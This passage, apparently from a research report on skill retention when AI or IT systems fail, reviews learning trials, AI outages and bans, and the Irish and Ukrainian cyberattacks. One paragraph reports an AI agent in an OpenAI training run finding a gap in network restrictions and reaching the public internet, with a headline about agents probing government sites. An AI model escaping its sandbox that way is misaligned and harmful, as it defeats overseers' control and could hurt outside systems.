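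The evidence for workers is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI. Shen and Tamkin cite two studies in which the benefit disappeared once people no longer had the AI. In one, people used AI for everyday writing such as performance reviews, and in the other, consultants without technical training used it for data science. Losing the benefit does not mean that these people became worse at the work than they were before.

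### Why some people gained and others lost

Differences in study time explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes fixed the study period at 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of it. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. Outside a laboratory, many people use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI users who spent as long on their homework as everyone else got the same exam scores. The lower scores were mostly among AI users who finished fastest.

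Time cannot be the whole explanation, because Shen and Tamkin's two groups took about equally long and the AI users still learned less. The participants' goals may also matter. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, and Liu's participants also earned the same whether or not they solved anything. The Middlebury students had a reason to use the AI to understand the subject, because they knew they would be tested on it that day and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a cash lottery. An office that rewards staff for output is closer to Shen and Tamkin's trial than to the Middlebury one.

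None of these trials varied people's goals, so this explanation remains a guess. The failure of Maier's points scheme is a reason for caution, although the scheme rewarded people for avoiding help rather than for what they had learned.

The tests differed too. The Middlebury tests mainly covered facts and concepts, which a chatbot that explains things well can teach. The largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial was in finding faults, which people learn by making mistakes and correcting them. But the dental students in Wuhan gained in practical skill, so AI help does not always harm hands-on skills.

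Learners are poor judges of the effect. Students in the Middlebury control group thought AI would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain. Wu and colleagues found that people did worse after the hints were removed than their results with hints had suggested.

### What the trials leave open

The trials are short. Liu's sessions lasted about 15 minutes, Wu's lasted about an hour, and the longest trial in the table, in Sierra Leone, ran for eight weeks. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects would build up or fade with daily use, or whether they last even a few hours. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks after a lesson that began with AI-assisted practice questions. They found that how much the students retained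 depended on how their later practice with AI was organised. Because all the students had used AI at the start, the trial does not show how they would have done without it.

Some studies without random assignment cover longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of answers on a commercial learning platform from almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It reports that students spent less time on maths problems and learned less from them, which is consistent with the Turkish trial. But other things in schools changed over those years, and the researchers had to infer the effect of AI by comparing problems that a chatbot could easily solve with those it could not.

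Most of the trials also tested people who were learning something new. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were experienced, but Trio was new to all of them. Liu's adults had studied fractions at school, so their results come closer to testing an existing skill. Even so, a drop 15 minutes after someone starts using AI is too quick to be the slow decay that Tatel measured, and looks more like a change in effort or a lack of warm-up.

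Among these trials, a study of patent lawyers by the economist David Autor and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes cite, comes closest to testing established professionals. Using an AI drafting assistant improved senior lawyers' later work without it, but not junior lawyers'. One possible reason is that the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the assistant's drafts. The result does not support the idea that brief AI use damages an expert's skill, but it does not show what happens after several years. Evidence on people who have used AI at work for months comes mainly from outages and bans.

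The AI in these trials was also often unrealistically good. Wu's hints were always right, and Liu's assistant already had the solutions. Taking such a tool away imitates an outage, but not the harder case in which the tool keeps running and people cannot trust it. Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers that came closer to this case. The researchers chose a business problem because the AI would get it wrong, and people with AI were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer than people without it. Because they still had the AI, this result shows misplaced trust rather than lost skill.

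None of the researchers who found a loss measured how much unaided practice people would have needed to catch up. Shen and Tamkin's programmers might have closed the gap with another hour on Trio, or it might have taken them weeks. If an employer withdrew AI with a few months' notice, the practice needed to catch up would matter more than people's scores on the day of the trial.

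## AI outages, bans and withdrawals at work

When an AI tool fails at work, people lose it in the middle of real tasks, often after months of use. Outages and bans can therefore show how people manage without a tool they have built into their jobs, which short trials cannot.

An unplanned interruption is a useful test of how people work without AI because neither workers nor managers choose who loses the tool or when. If a company drops an assistant that its staff dislike, a small fall in output may only mean that the assistant was bad. The people who lose an assistant in a server crash, however, are probably much like those who still have it. Economists call this a natural experiment, and it only works if the cause of the interruption has nothing to do with the work. A system that crashes when too many customers write in at once will fail at the busiest times, when staff would have struggled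 anyway.

### Customer-support agents when the AI went down

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who worked by chat for a large business-software firm. An AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. It raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Crowston and Bolici's example of a deskilled job comes from an earlier version of this study.

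The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. Its maker kept reports on the worst failures, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them to identify the affected periods. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

The researchers found that, compared with before agents got the AI, chats were 10–15% shorter when it was working and 15–25% shorter during outages. When it failed, agents who had used it for one month were barely faster than before they got it, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. If agents had simply come to depend on the AI, longer use should have made outages harder for them.

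The exact figures are doubtful because they imply that agents gained more with the AI off than on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that outages were rare, which makes the estimates noisy, and that customers may have had different problems during them. The results suggest that agents kept some of their gain, but they don't show how much. The researchers could use only chat length as an outcome because they did not know which individual chats had ended with the problem solved, and a chat can be short because the agent gave up.

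Agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely in their first month with it became much faster during outages, while those who had often ignored them did not, even after long access. Practice alone also makes agents faster, and those who never had the AI went from solving about 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5 over eight to ten months. But both groups with the AI were gaining experience, so experience doesn't easily explain the difference between them. Agents chose how closely to follow the AI, though, and those who followed it may have been keener to learn.

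In several of the trials with students and programmers, people who had the AI do the work for them learned the least. Customer support may differ because agents soon see how a customer reacts to a suggested reply, and will probably get a similar question before long. Payroll, taxes and account management made up half of all chats, and 16 topics covered more than 90%. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, by contrast, had only two tasks to learn from.

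These agents also got regular unaided practice, because the assistant offered nothing in about a third of their chats. That may have helped preserve their skills, though the Polish endoscopists' detection rates fell despite regular work without AI.

The outage analysis did not look separately at the most skilled agents. With the AI, they gained little speed and the quality of their chats fell slightly, yet they followed more of its suggestions over time. A firm would rely most on these agents if the AI were unavailable for long, but the study doesn't show whether they had become worse at working without it.

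### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI responded to the concerns and restored access in late April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses public records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code, to measure how the ban affected programmers.

They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effects of anything that influenced all four countries alike, such as the approach of Easter. They classed users who had opened their GitHub accounts in 2017 or later as less experienced.

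| Outcome | Less experienced: average | Less experienced: effect of ban | Experienced: average | Experienced: effect of ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of producing any output on a given day | 23.4% | +1.9 points (p < 0.10) | 22.9% | −0.8 points (not significant) |
| Share of proposed code changes that project owners accepted | 2.6% | +1.2 points (p < 0.01) | 4.7% | −0.3 points (not significant) |
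| Chance of closing an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day | 0.9% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 2.0% | −0.8 points (p < 0.10) |

The acceptance figures are low because most users propose no changes on most days. Less experienced programmers did slightly more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues, a task Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as more routine.

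Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's code was often wrong in early 2023 and that beginners could not tell. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. They found no similar pattern in two periods without a ban, including the week before Easter 2022. The improvement peaked two days after the ban and then shrank, perhaps because beginners still preferred ChatGPT to looking things up or learning to do the work themselves.

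*Beyond Code* (2025), a second study of Italy's ban, estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. Kreitmeir and Raschky, by contrast, estimated a small rise for all users, which could easily be due to chance. People could get round the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's location, and Italian searches for VPNs jumped. Both studies may therefore understate the effect of a ban that nobody could evade.

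The ban is a weak test of fallback competence. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few programmers could have lost a skill by using it, and GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, was still available. The age of a GitHub account is also only a rough measure of experience, since a programmer with twenty years' experience may have joined the site in 2019. The study is better evidence on whether an early chatbot helped programmers than on whether they could work without AI. A ban on today's coding tools, which can carry out whole tasks, could have a very different effect.

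### More outages, but few measurements

AI services now fail often enough to provide many more natural experiments. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports Ookla's analysis of problems that US users posted on the website Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of reports. Four major AI apps together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Some of the rise may be due to the apps having more users to file reports.

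No known study measures how much work people did, or how well, during outages of ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot in 2025 or 2026. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* uses unexpected ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment, but to test whether AI leads small investors to trade alike. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, analyses Reddit discussions of the December 2024 ChatGPT outage. It describes emotional attachment as well as practical reliance, but people who post about an outage may be the ones it upset most.

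Employers could fill much of this gap. A company that logs its staff's work could repeat the customer-support analysis with current tools and also check whether the work was correct.

The most detailed study of individual workers is *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), in which Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher. The participants wrote at least five diary entries a day and then gave an interview of about an hour.

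The participants underestimated how long tasks would take. Some put work off until the study ended, and others accepted rougher writing than usual. Many felt awkward about asking other people for help, though two who did ask found it more useful than the AI. They also felt that they understood their work better and that it was more their own.

Oh and colleagues argue that the difficulties arose because people had reorganised their work around instant help, not because they had lost skills. Someone who no longer keeps notes because a chatbot can summarise everything will struggle on the first day without it, however capable they are. But some participants did describe missing skills. The developer said he couldn't even catch a bug. One student, whose case sounds like never-skilling, said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never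 coded without ChatGPT.

Nobody measured the participants' work, so it is unclear whether it was any worse, or by how much. They also knew the AI would be back after four days, which made it easy to wait.

### Developers who would not work without AI

Some people now refuse to work without AI, even when researchers pay them to. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this while trying to measure how much AI speeds up programmers (METR, 2026). In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

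METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools. The data covered 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks on their own projects. Developers listed each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

| Developers | Time per task with AI, compared with no AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 who returned from the first experiment | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
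| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

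METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the slower work. But its interviews and surveys suggest the main reason was that developers expected more from AI. They may expect too much, since METR's earlier study found that developers' own estimates of their gains could be quite unreliable.

If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment underestimates the benefit of AI. It also overestimates how well people manage without AI, because the data leave out the tasks they would have found slowest or hardest to do by hand. The same problem would affect any test of fallback competence that relies on volunteers.

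Someone who refuses to do a task by hand may still have the skill. The developer facing a 20-hour task, for example, expected to be able to finish it. But an employer who needs people to go back to manual work also depends on their willingness, and some may prefer to wait for the AI to return.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and giving everyone a fixed set of tasks so that nobody can hold back the difficult ones. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, but it expects that to drive away even more of the people who dislike working without AI. Airlines can solve this problem more easily by making a test part of their pilots' duties, as in Haslbeck's study.

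### Two withdrawals in 2026

Two AI developers withdrew their own models in 2026, one under a government order and the other by choice after a security failure.

On 12 June, days after launching Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended both models. The US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, Anthropic said it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its suspension (Schenck 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*).

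No published study shows how users managed in the meantime. They had used the lost model for only a few days and still had others, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so many probably went back to what they had been using the week before. The episode therefore tested how easily people can switch AI models, but hardly tested whether they could do the work themselves.

The model's return may have caused more confusion than its absence. Anthropic added a filter that sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, and it warned that the filter would catch some legitimate coding work. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports developers' complaints about the filter and about usage limits. A benchmarking group, BridgeMind, claimed that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, but nobody has independently verified that figure. If the fall was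 real, users who relied on the model as before could get worse results from a tool with the same name. The notice helps by telling users when they are getting a different model.

On 20 September an AI agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the pause was to last until the company had confirmed the gap was closed and tested its systems further for weaknesses. It was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

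There is no published account of how OpenAI's staff worked during the September pause, but slightly more is known about the first pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped its advanced models from doing work in its research clusters that could involve running code or reaching the internet. It later restored a more limited and secure way to run code, and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of these types of work were still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter security requirements had caused "significant costs and delays" to its research.

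Those delays don't measure how well staff worked without AI, because they also reflect the engineering needed to secure the systems, and OpenAI did not separate the two. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety, so some staff may have changed projects instead of doing the paused work by hand. People could not have taken over much of that work, because nobody can train a language model by hand.

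### A few days without AI and a few months

These interruptions differ in length, in what people could use instead, and in whether anyone measured their work.

| Interruption | Length | What people could still use | Measure of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support-assistant outages | Minutes to hours | Their own knowledge of the job | Length of chats |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | About four weeks, of which Kreitmeir and Raschky studied four working days | GitHub Copilot, or ChatGPT through a VPN | Activity on GitHub |
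| South Korean diary study | Four working days | Search engines and other people | None |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 18 or 19 days | Other AI models | None published |
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks for some training, longer for other work | A limited way to run code | None published |

Researchers measured people's work during only two of the interruptions, and the periods they studied were also very short. The results can show whether people cope for a few hours or days, but people can do that without much skill by postponing difficult work, accepting lower quality or switching to another tool.

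Postponing work stops helping as the interruption gets longer. Suppose a team receives 100 requests a day and can handle all of them with AI but only 80 without it. A one-day outage leaves 20 requests, which the team can clear with a little overtime. After 60 working days without AI, the backlog is 1,200 requests, equal to 12 full days of work even with the AI back.

People could not simply switch to another model if a government banned them all or if infrastructure the models share failed. Oh and colleagues mention that an outage in November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services.

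A long absence could also be easier than the first few days suggest, because people would relearn what they had forgotten, find the colleagues who know the answers, and stop planning their day around instant help. One of the South Korean participants thought people would talk to each other more if they went without language models for a year. None of the measurements lasted long enough to show whether performance would recover, or how quickly.

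## Hospitals and a power grid that went back to manual work

Hospitals and electricity companies can postpone very little of their work, unlike many office workers who lose an AI assistant. Hackers disabled the computer systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015 and of Ireland's health service in 2021, and staff had to work by hand. These were ordinary systems that stored records or controlled equipment. The two attacks show that returning a public service to manual work requires equipment that people can still operate by hand, enough people who know how, and rehearsal.

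### How the attack on Ireland's health service spread

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides Ireland's public health services. In 2021 it had 54 acute hospitals, more than 70,000 computers and other devices, and about 130,000 staff, including staff at organisations it funds. The fullest account of the attack is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned.

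On 16 March 2021 an HSE employee received an email with a malicious Excel file attached, and opened the file two days later. The antivirus software on that computer had not been updated for more than a year. Over the next eight weeks the attackers took over accounts with administrator rights, copied data and moved from one organisation's servers to another's. The national health network had few internal barriers, so staff could easily reach the software they needed, but intruders could also move around easily.

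Between 7 and 12 May the attackers broke into the HSE's servers and the systems of seven hospitals. One hospital noticed malicious activity on 10 May, another warned the HSE on 12 May, and the antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team on 13 May. The HSE, which had about 15 full-time cybersecurity staff, did not open an investigation.

At 1 a.m. on Friday 14 May the attackers launched Conti, a ransomware program that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. Hospitals began reporting encrypted systems before 3 a.m. To stop the spread, the HSE switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national network from the internet. Its managers later told PwC that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of the HSE's systems. The US health department, HHS, calls the attack the largest known on a health service's computer systems.

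### Working on paper

The HSE told hospitals and clinics to focus on emergency, urgent and time-critical care. That morning 31 of the 54 acute hospitals announced cancellations, including outpatient clinics, scans, some laboratory tests and some planned operations. Radiotherapy stopped at the HSE's five centres. Emergency care continued, and the attack did not affect the ambulance service.

For the rest, staff went back to older methods or invented new ones:

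| What staff lost | What they used instead | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic ordering of laboratory tests | Handwritten forms, which they carried to the laboratory and back | Delays and a higher risk of error |
| Electronic patient records | Paper charts and temporary record numbers | No access to patients' histories, and months of matching temporary records to the permanent ones |
| Appointment lists | The letters patients brought with them | One hospital did not know how to process people who came without a letter |
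| Radiotherapy plans | New scans, some of them from nearby private clinics | Treatment could not safely continue without the new images |
| Email and networked phones | Mobile phones, fax, WhatsApp and meetings | Some staff first heard of the attack on the local news |

Information often failed to reach the people who needed it. One surgeon phoned a family doctor looking for a patient who was due for surgery, but the patient had already had the operation. Some hospitals told patients to come in unless they heard otherwise, while others told them to stay at home unless the hospital called.

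Community services, which used little IT beyond email, generally fared better than hospitals. PwC concluded that the parts of the health service that still relied on paper records were arguably the best equipped for a long outage. The four maternity hospitals that used a shared electronic record had to switch to paper charts. They had planned for short interruptions, such as a software upgrade, but not for weeks without access to mothers' medical histories.

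PwC based this judgement on documents, interviews and workshops, not on a comparison of patients' results. Nobody could measure the effect on patients at the time because many of the paper records had not yet been entered into the computers. Covid-19 and a shortage of consultants were also disrupting care that year. Hospitals clearly did less, but it is unclear how much worse the remaining care was or whether patients came to harm.

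The main findings on preparation concern plans, responsibilities and exercises. They do not show whether clinicians who had only used electronic records coped worse than colleagues who had once worked on paper. Ireland was probably an easy test because parts of the service had never stopped using paper. A hospital that had been fully electronic for twenty years would have far fewer people who could show the others how a paper ward works.

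### Four months to recover

The Irish government refused to pay, but the attackers published the key anyway on 20 May. Recovery was still slow. Technicians had to load decryption software onto every device before the device could be used again, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General. The Defence Forces were among those who helped.

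By 14 June, a month after the attack, technicians had decrypted about 47% of the servers and restored about 51% of the applications. By 21 September they had recovered all the servers and 1,075 of 1,087 applications. Without the key, recovery would probably have taken much longer, because the HSE had designed its backups to restore single systems rather than hundreds at once. It would probably also have lost a lot of data, because it copied the backups to offline tape only periodically.

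Many staff were exhausted before the attack, after more than a year of the pandemic. Managers identified a risk of burnout among the people running the response, brought in occupational health staff to check on them, and introduced rotas. Hospital staff also dealt with frustrated and sometimes aggressive patients. People can make up for missing systems by working harder for a few days, but keeping that up for four months is much more difficult.

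### What the HSE had prepared for

The HSE had plans for storms, pandemics, serious accidents and terrorist attacks, all of which bring a sudden rush of patients. The planners had assumed that the HSE's own buildings, staff and computers would still be working, and they had no plan for losing all IT for weeks. PwC found no evidence that the HSE's national crisis team had ever rehearsed the loss of critical systems.

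Some hospitals had manual procedures ready for particular tasks, while others had to improvise. Hospitals could not always open their plans because they had no printed copies. Response teams spent the first days drawing up phone lists, equipment registers and lists of the services to restore first, all of which they could have prepared in advance. In the first week, technical priorities largely determined the order in which systems came back. The HSE did not formally prioritise the systems that patient care depended on until the eleventh day.

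Staff were nevertheless good at coping. The national crisis team, which had met regularly during the pandemic, convened at 8:30 on the morning of the attack. Interviewees described health workers as "perpetually responding to emergencies" and therefore naturally skilled at it. But PwC thought confidence in the HSE's ability to react had made advance preparation seem less necessary. Air France had drawn similar reassurance from its crews' success in handling airspeed failures.

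PwC recommended that organisations define workarounds for losing all their IT for up to several weeks. It told the HSE to keep printed copies of its plans, test that its workarounds are safe for patients, and run exercises every year. But it didn't recommend keeping paper records as a safeguard. It saw the success of the paper-based services as a sign of how much the HSE still needed to modernise, and wanted new systems that are harder to break and have a fallback when they fail. That is reasonable, since paper causes delays and errors every day while an attack like this is rare. But as each service goes electronic, staff lose some of the practice that helped them in 2021.

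### Ukraine: closing the breakers by hand

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies in Ukraine. The main technical account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity specialists, and E-ISAC, through which North American electricity companies share information about threats. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services, but the analysis does not identify who was responsible.

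The three companies distributed electricity from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses. The electricity passes through substations, where circuit breakers can cut or restore the current. Dispatchers in a control room watch the network and open or close breakers remotely through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system.

As in Ireland, the attackers got in through emails with malicious Office files. They had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They stole passwords, used them to reach the control systems and learned how each company's system worked. On the day they took several steps, not all of them at every company:

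- They took over the dispatchers' workstations, locked the dispatchers out and used the companies' own control software to open the breakers.
- They erased workstations and servers, so that the companies could not quickly get the control systems back.
- They installed faulty software on the devices that pass commands to the substations. Even a working control room could then not have closed the breakers remotely.
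- They reprogrammed a backup power supply so that at least one company would also lose power in its own buildings.
- They flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not get through.

The breakers still worked. An earlier SANS post, *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, describes how field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours. At one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, the attack began at about 3:30 p.m. and the last customers were reconnected by 6:56 p.m.

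SANS and E-ISAC give a total of at least 27 substations for the three companies and say that the real number was probably higher. It must have been higher, because Kyivoblenergo alone reported 30.

After restoring power, the companies at first ran their networks without the control systems, which were still infected. Two months later, a US Department of Homeland Security report found that the companies were still operating under constraints.

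### Would a more automated grid have coped?

SANS praised the Ukrainian crews but warned that running a grid without an automated control centre is risky, and that companies more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. The warning is an informed opinion from specialists in industrial control systems, and the post does not explain it further or support it with figures.

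Bainbridge's argument also applies to a whole company. A company that operates its breakers remotely has less need to keep crews near its substations, and the crews it keeps get less practice at switching by hand. Its dispatchers may also depend on the control system to know which parts of the network are safe to reconnect.

But the Ukrainian companies also relied on automation. SANS and E-ISAC suggest that their level of automation made them attractive targets, since the attackers could open breakers remotely at many substations. The companies had nevertheless kept the means to work manually. A highly automated company could do the same if it paid for local controls and trained crews, so the warning applies most to companies that save money by giving these up.

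The outage was also small. SANS and E-ISAC rated its effect on Ukraine's power system as low because it affected a small share of the country's customers for a few hours. The outage does not show whether crews could have reconnected ten times as many substations that same evening.

### The four conditions compared

Ukraine took six hours to restore power and Ireland took four months to restore its computers, so the two times are not directly comparable. Ukraine's control systems also took months to return to normal, and Ireland's emergency care never stopped. The main difference is how much service each country could provide by hand while the computers were down.

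| Condition | Ireland, 2021 | Ukraine, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment people can work by hand | Paper, phones and fax for many tasks, but no substitute for lost records and radiotherapy plans | Breakers that crews could close at the substation |
| People who know how | Parts of the service still used paper every day | Field staff could run substations manually |
| Enough people | Only after hospitals cut non-urgent care | Enough for about 30 substations or more |
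| Rehearsal | Long experience of emergencies, but no exercise for losing all IT | No account of any rehearsal |

The equipment explains much of the difference. Once a crew has closed a breaker, the current keeps flowing until someone or something changes the network, which is why SANS's team had seen many control systems fail without any interruption to the supply. In a hospital, by contrast, each patient needs new tests, results, prescriptions and decisions, and each of these takes longer on paper. Skill also cannot replace information that exists only in a computer, so an experienced radiotherapist who has lost a patient's treatment plan still needs new scans.

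In both countries, people seem to have kept their manual skills partly because modernisation was incomplete. Irish staff in the paper-based services had kept working as they always had. Neither SANS account explains how the Ukrainian crews learned to run substations by hand or how recently they had done so, but nothing suggests that the companies had a programme to preserve the skill. Skills kept this way last only until the people who have them retire, which was Bainbridge's worry about automated plants.

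The number of people needed depends on how much extra work the manual method takes and how long it has to last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew needs an hour to reach a substation and reconnect it. Ten crews could reconnect 30 substations in three hours, but 300 substations would take them 30 hours, however skilled they were. The HSE could not add thousands of nurses and clerks to carry forms, so it cancelled appointments to reduce the immediate workload, but those patients still needed treatment.

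The evidence on rehearsal is weaker, because neither case allows a comparison between people who had and had not rehearsed. The Ukrainian crews did well without any recorded rehearsal, perhaps because closing a breaker was part of their ordinary work. Ireland provides better evidence for the value of rehearsal, because its managers spent hours on phone lists and priorities, a delay that an exercise can prevent. An exercise would also have revealed that the plans existed only on computers. SANS and E-ISAC advise electricity companies to practise cutting off remote access and to prepare for running entirely on manual control. Such drills can also be used to measure fallback competence.

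### What carries over to AI

The Irish systems stored and carried information but did little of the clinicians' thinking for them. A doctor who lost the laboratory system still knew which test to order and what the result meant. If she had lost an AI that read scans and suggested treatments, she would also have had to make judgements that she might not have practised for years. The Irish case therefore shows that clinicians can work without their usual records, but not whether they could diagnose as well without an AI they had come to rely on, which the colonoscopy studies examined.

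When AI fails, equipment is often less of a problem than it was in Ireland. An endoscopist whose detection software fails still has the camera picture, and a programmer whose assistant fails can still open and edit the code. If the AI alone stops, the records, phones and email keep working.

The number of people is likely to matter more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insurer once employed 100 clerks who each settled ten claims a day, and that 20 clerks now settle the same 1,000 claims with AI. If the AI stops, those 20 can settle only 200 claims a day, even if none of them has lost any skill. Like the Irish hospitals, the insurer would have to decide which cases could wait. Recruiting and training 80 more clerks would take months.

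Ireland also had outside help that might be missing in an AI failure. Some hospitals sent cancer patients to private clinics for new scans because the clinics' equipment still worked. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that electricity companies agree to share spare parts and staff. If most hospitals or insurers in a country relied on the same AI provider, they would all lose it at once, and none would have capacity to help the others. The HSE's open network also put many hospitals at risk together, because attackers could move from one to the next.

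Neither attack tested whether people would notice a system that was running but giving wrong answers. The attackers were inside the systems for weeks or months while staff worked as usual. When they struck, hospital files became unreadable and the lights went out, so everyone knew something was wrong. If an AI began making plausible mistakes, there might be no such obvious sign.

Once people know that a system is unsafe, someone has to decide to switch it off. In Ireland, the HSE shut down systems that might still have been working because it could not tell how far the attackers had reached. Some hospital managers complained that the HSE had cut off the national systems without considering how much their hospitals depended on them, and PwC found no evidence that anyone had agreed beforehand who had the authority to do so. A hospital or company that might one day have to turn off a misbehaving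 AI needs to settle in advance who can give the order, which other work will stop with it, and what staff should do in the first hour.

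## Organisations that lost a skill, and whether lost skill comes back

Staff in Ireland and Ukraine could go back to manual work because enough of them still knew how. The US nuclear weapons programme and an accounting firm in northern Europe had each lost the ability to do something they once did routinely, and had to relearn it.

### An accounting firm and its software

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied AccComp, their name for a firm with nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units does other companies' accounting, including for fixed assets, which are things a company uses for years, such as buildings and machines. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over those years, which is called depreciation.

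In AccComp's country, company accounts and tax returns follow different rules. Suppose a machine costs €100,000, and in the first year its owner deducts €10,000 in the accounts but €25,000 on the tax return. An accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it every year. If nobody does, the books eventually stop matching, and the source of the error is hard to find.

AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program did the calculations and produced a report laid out like the tax form. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. The program seems to have been rule-based, which the researchers count as "cognitive automation" along with machine learning.

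AccComp took some sensible precautions. The program could show how it had reached a figure, its maker offered training, and AccComp made one accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date. But the program worked so well that the accountants gradually stopped doing three parts of the job:

| Part of the job | What accountants did once they had the program |
|---|---|
| Following each step of the calculation | They rarely opened the program's explanations |
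| Keeping up with tax law | One often tuned out during internal training, because the program already applied the rules |
| Checking reports before sending them | They sent reports to the tax agency unexamined, and one pasted in the program's suggested answers when the agency had questions |

In 2015 senior managers replaced the program to simplify the firm's IT. The new general accounting system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to Excel. The managers had not realised how much the accountants relied on the old program. The accountant in charge of keeping everyone up to date disagreed with the decision and left soon afterwards.

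Some months later, the tax agency and AccComp's clients started asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, because the program had always done it and the accountants did not know it was necessary. AccComp called in consultants from the program's maker, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said that the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

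The accountants had forgotten both which steps the task involved and how to do them. Everyone knew the program was gone, but the accounts looked complete to the people who had prepared them. A firm that asked its staff whether they could cope without a program might therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

Some of the accountants' difficulty came from losing skills and some from never having learned them. One who struggled had worked at AccComp for 15 years and had extensive experience with fixed assets before the program arrived. Two others had joined the department at about the same time as the program and had never learned the finer points.

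### How relying on the program fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with system dynamics, a method for tracing how the effects of a decision come back to influence later decisions. In a balancing loop, the effects pull things back towards where they started. In a reinforcing loop, they push things further away. At AccComp the sequence ran like this:

1. Fixed-asset accounting is slow and difficult, so people look for a way to make it easier.
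2. They can practise until it becomes easy, which takes a long time, or hand it to a program, which helps at once. Both are balancing loops, because both reduce the burden.
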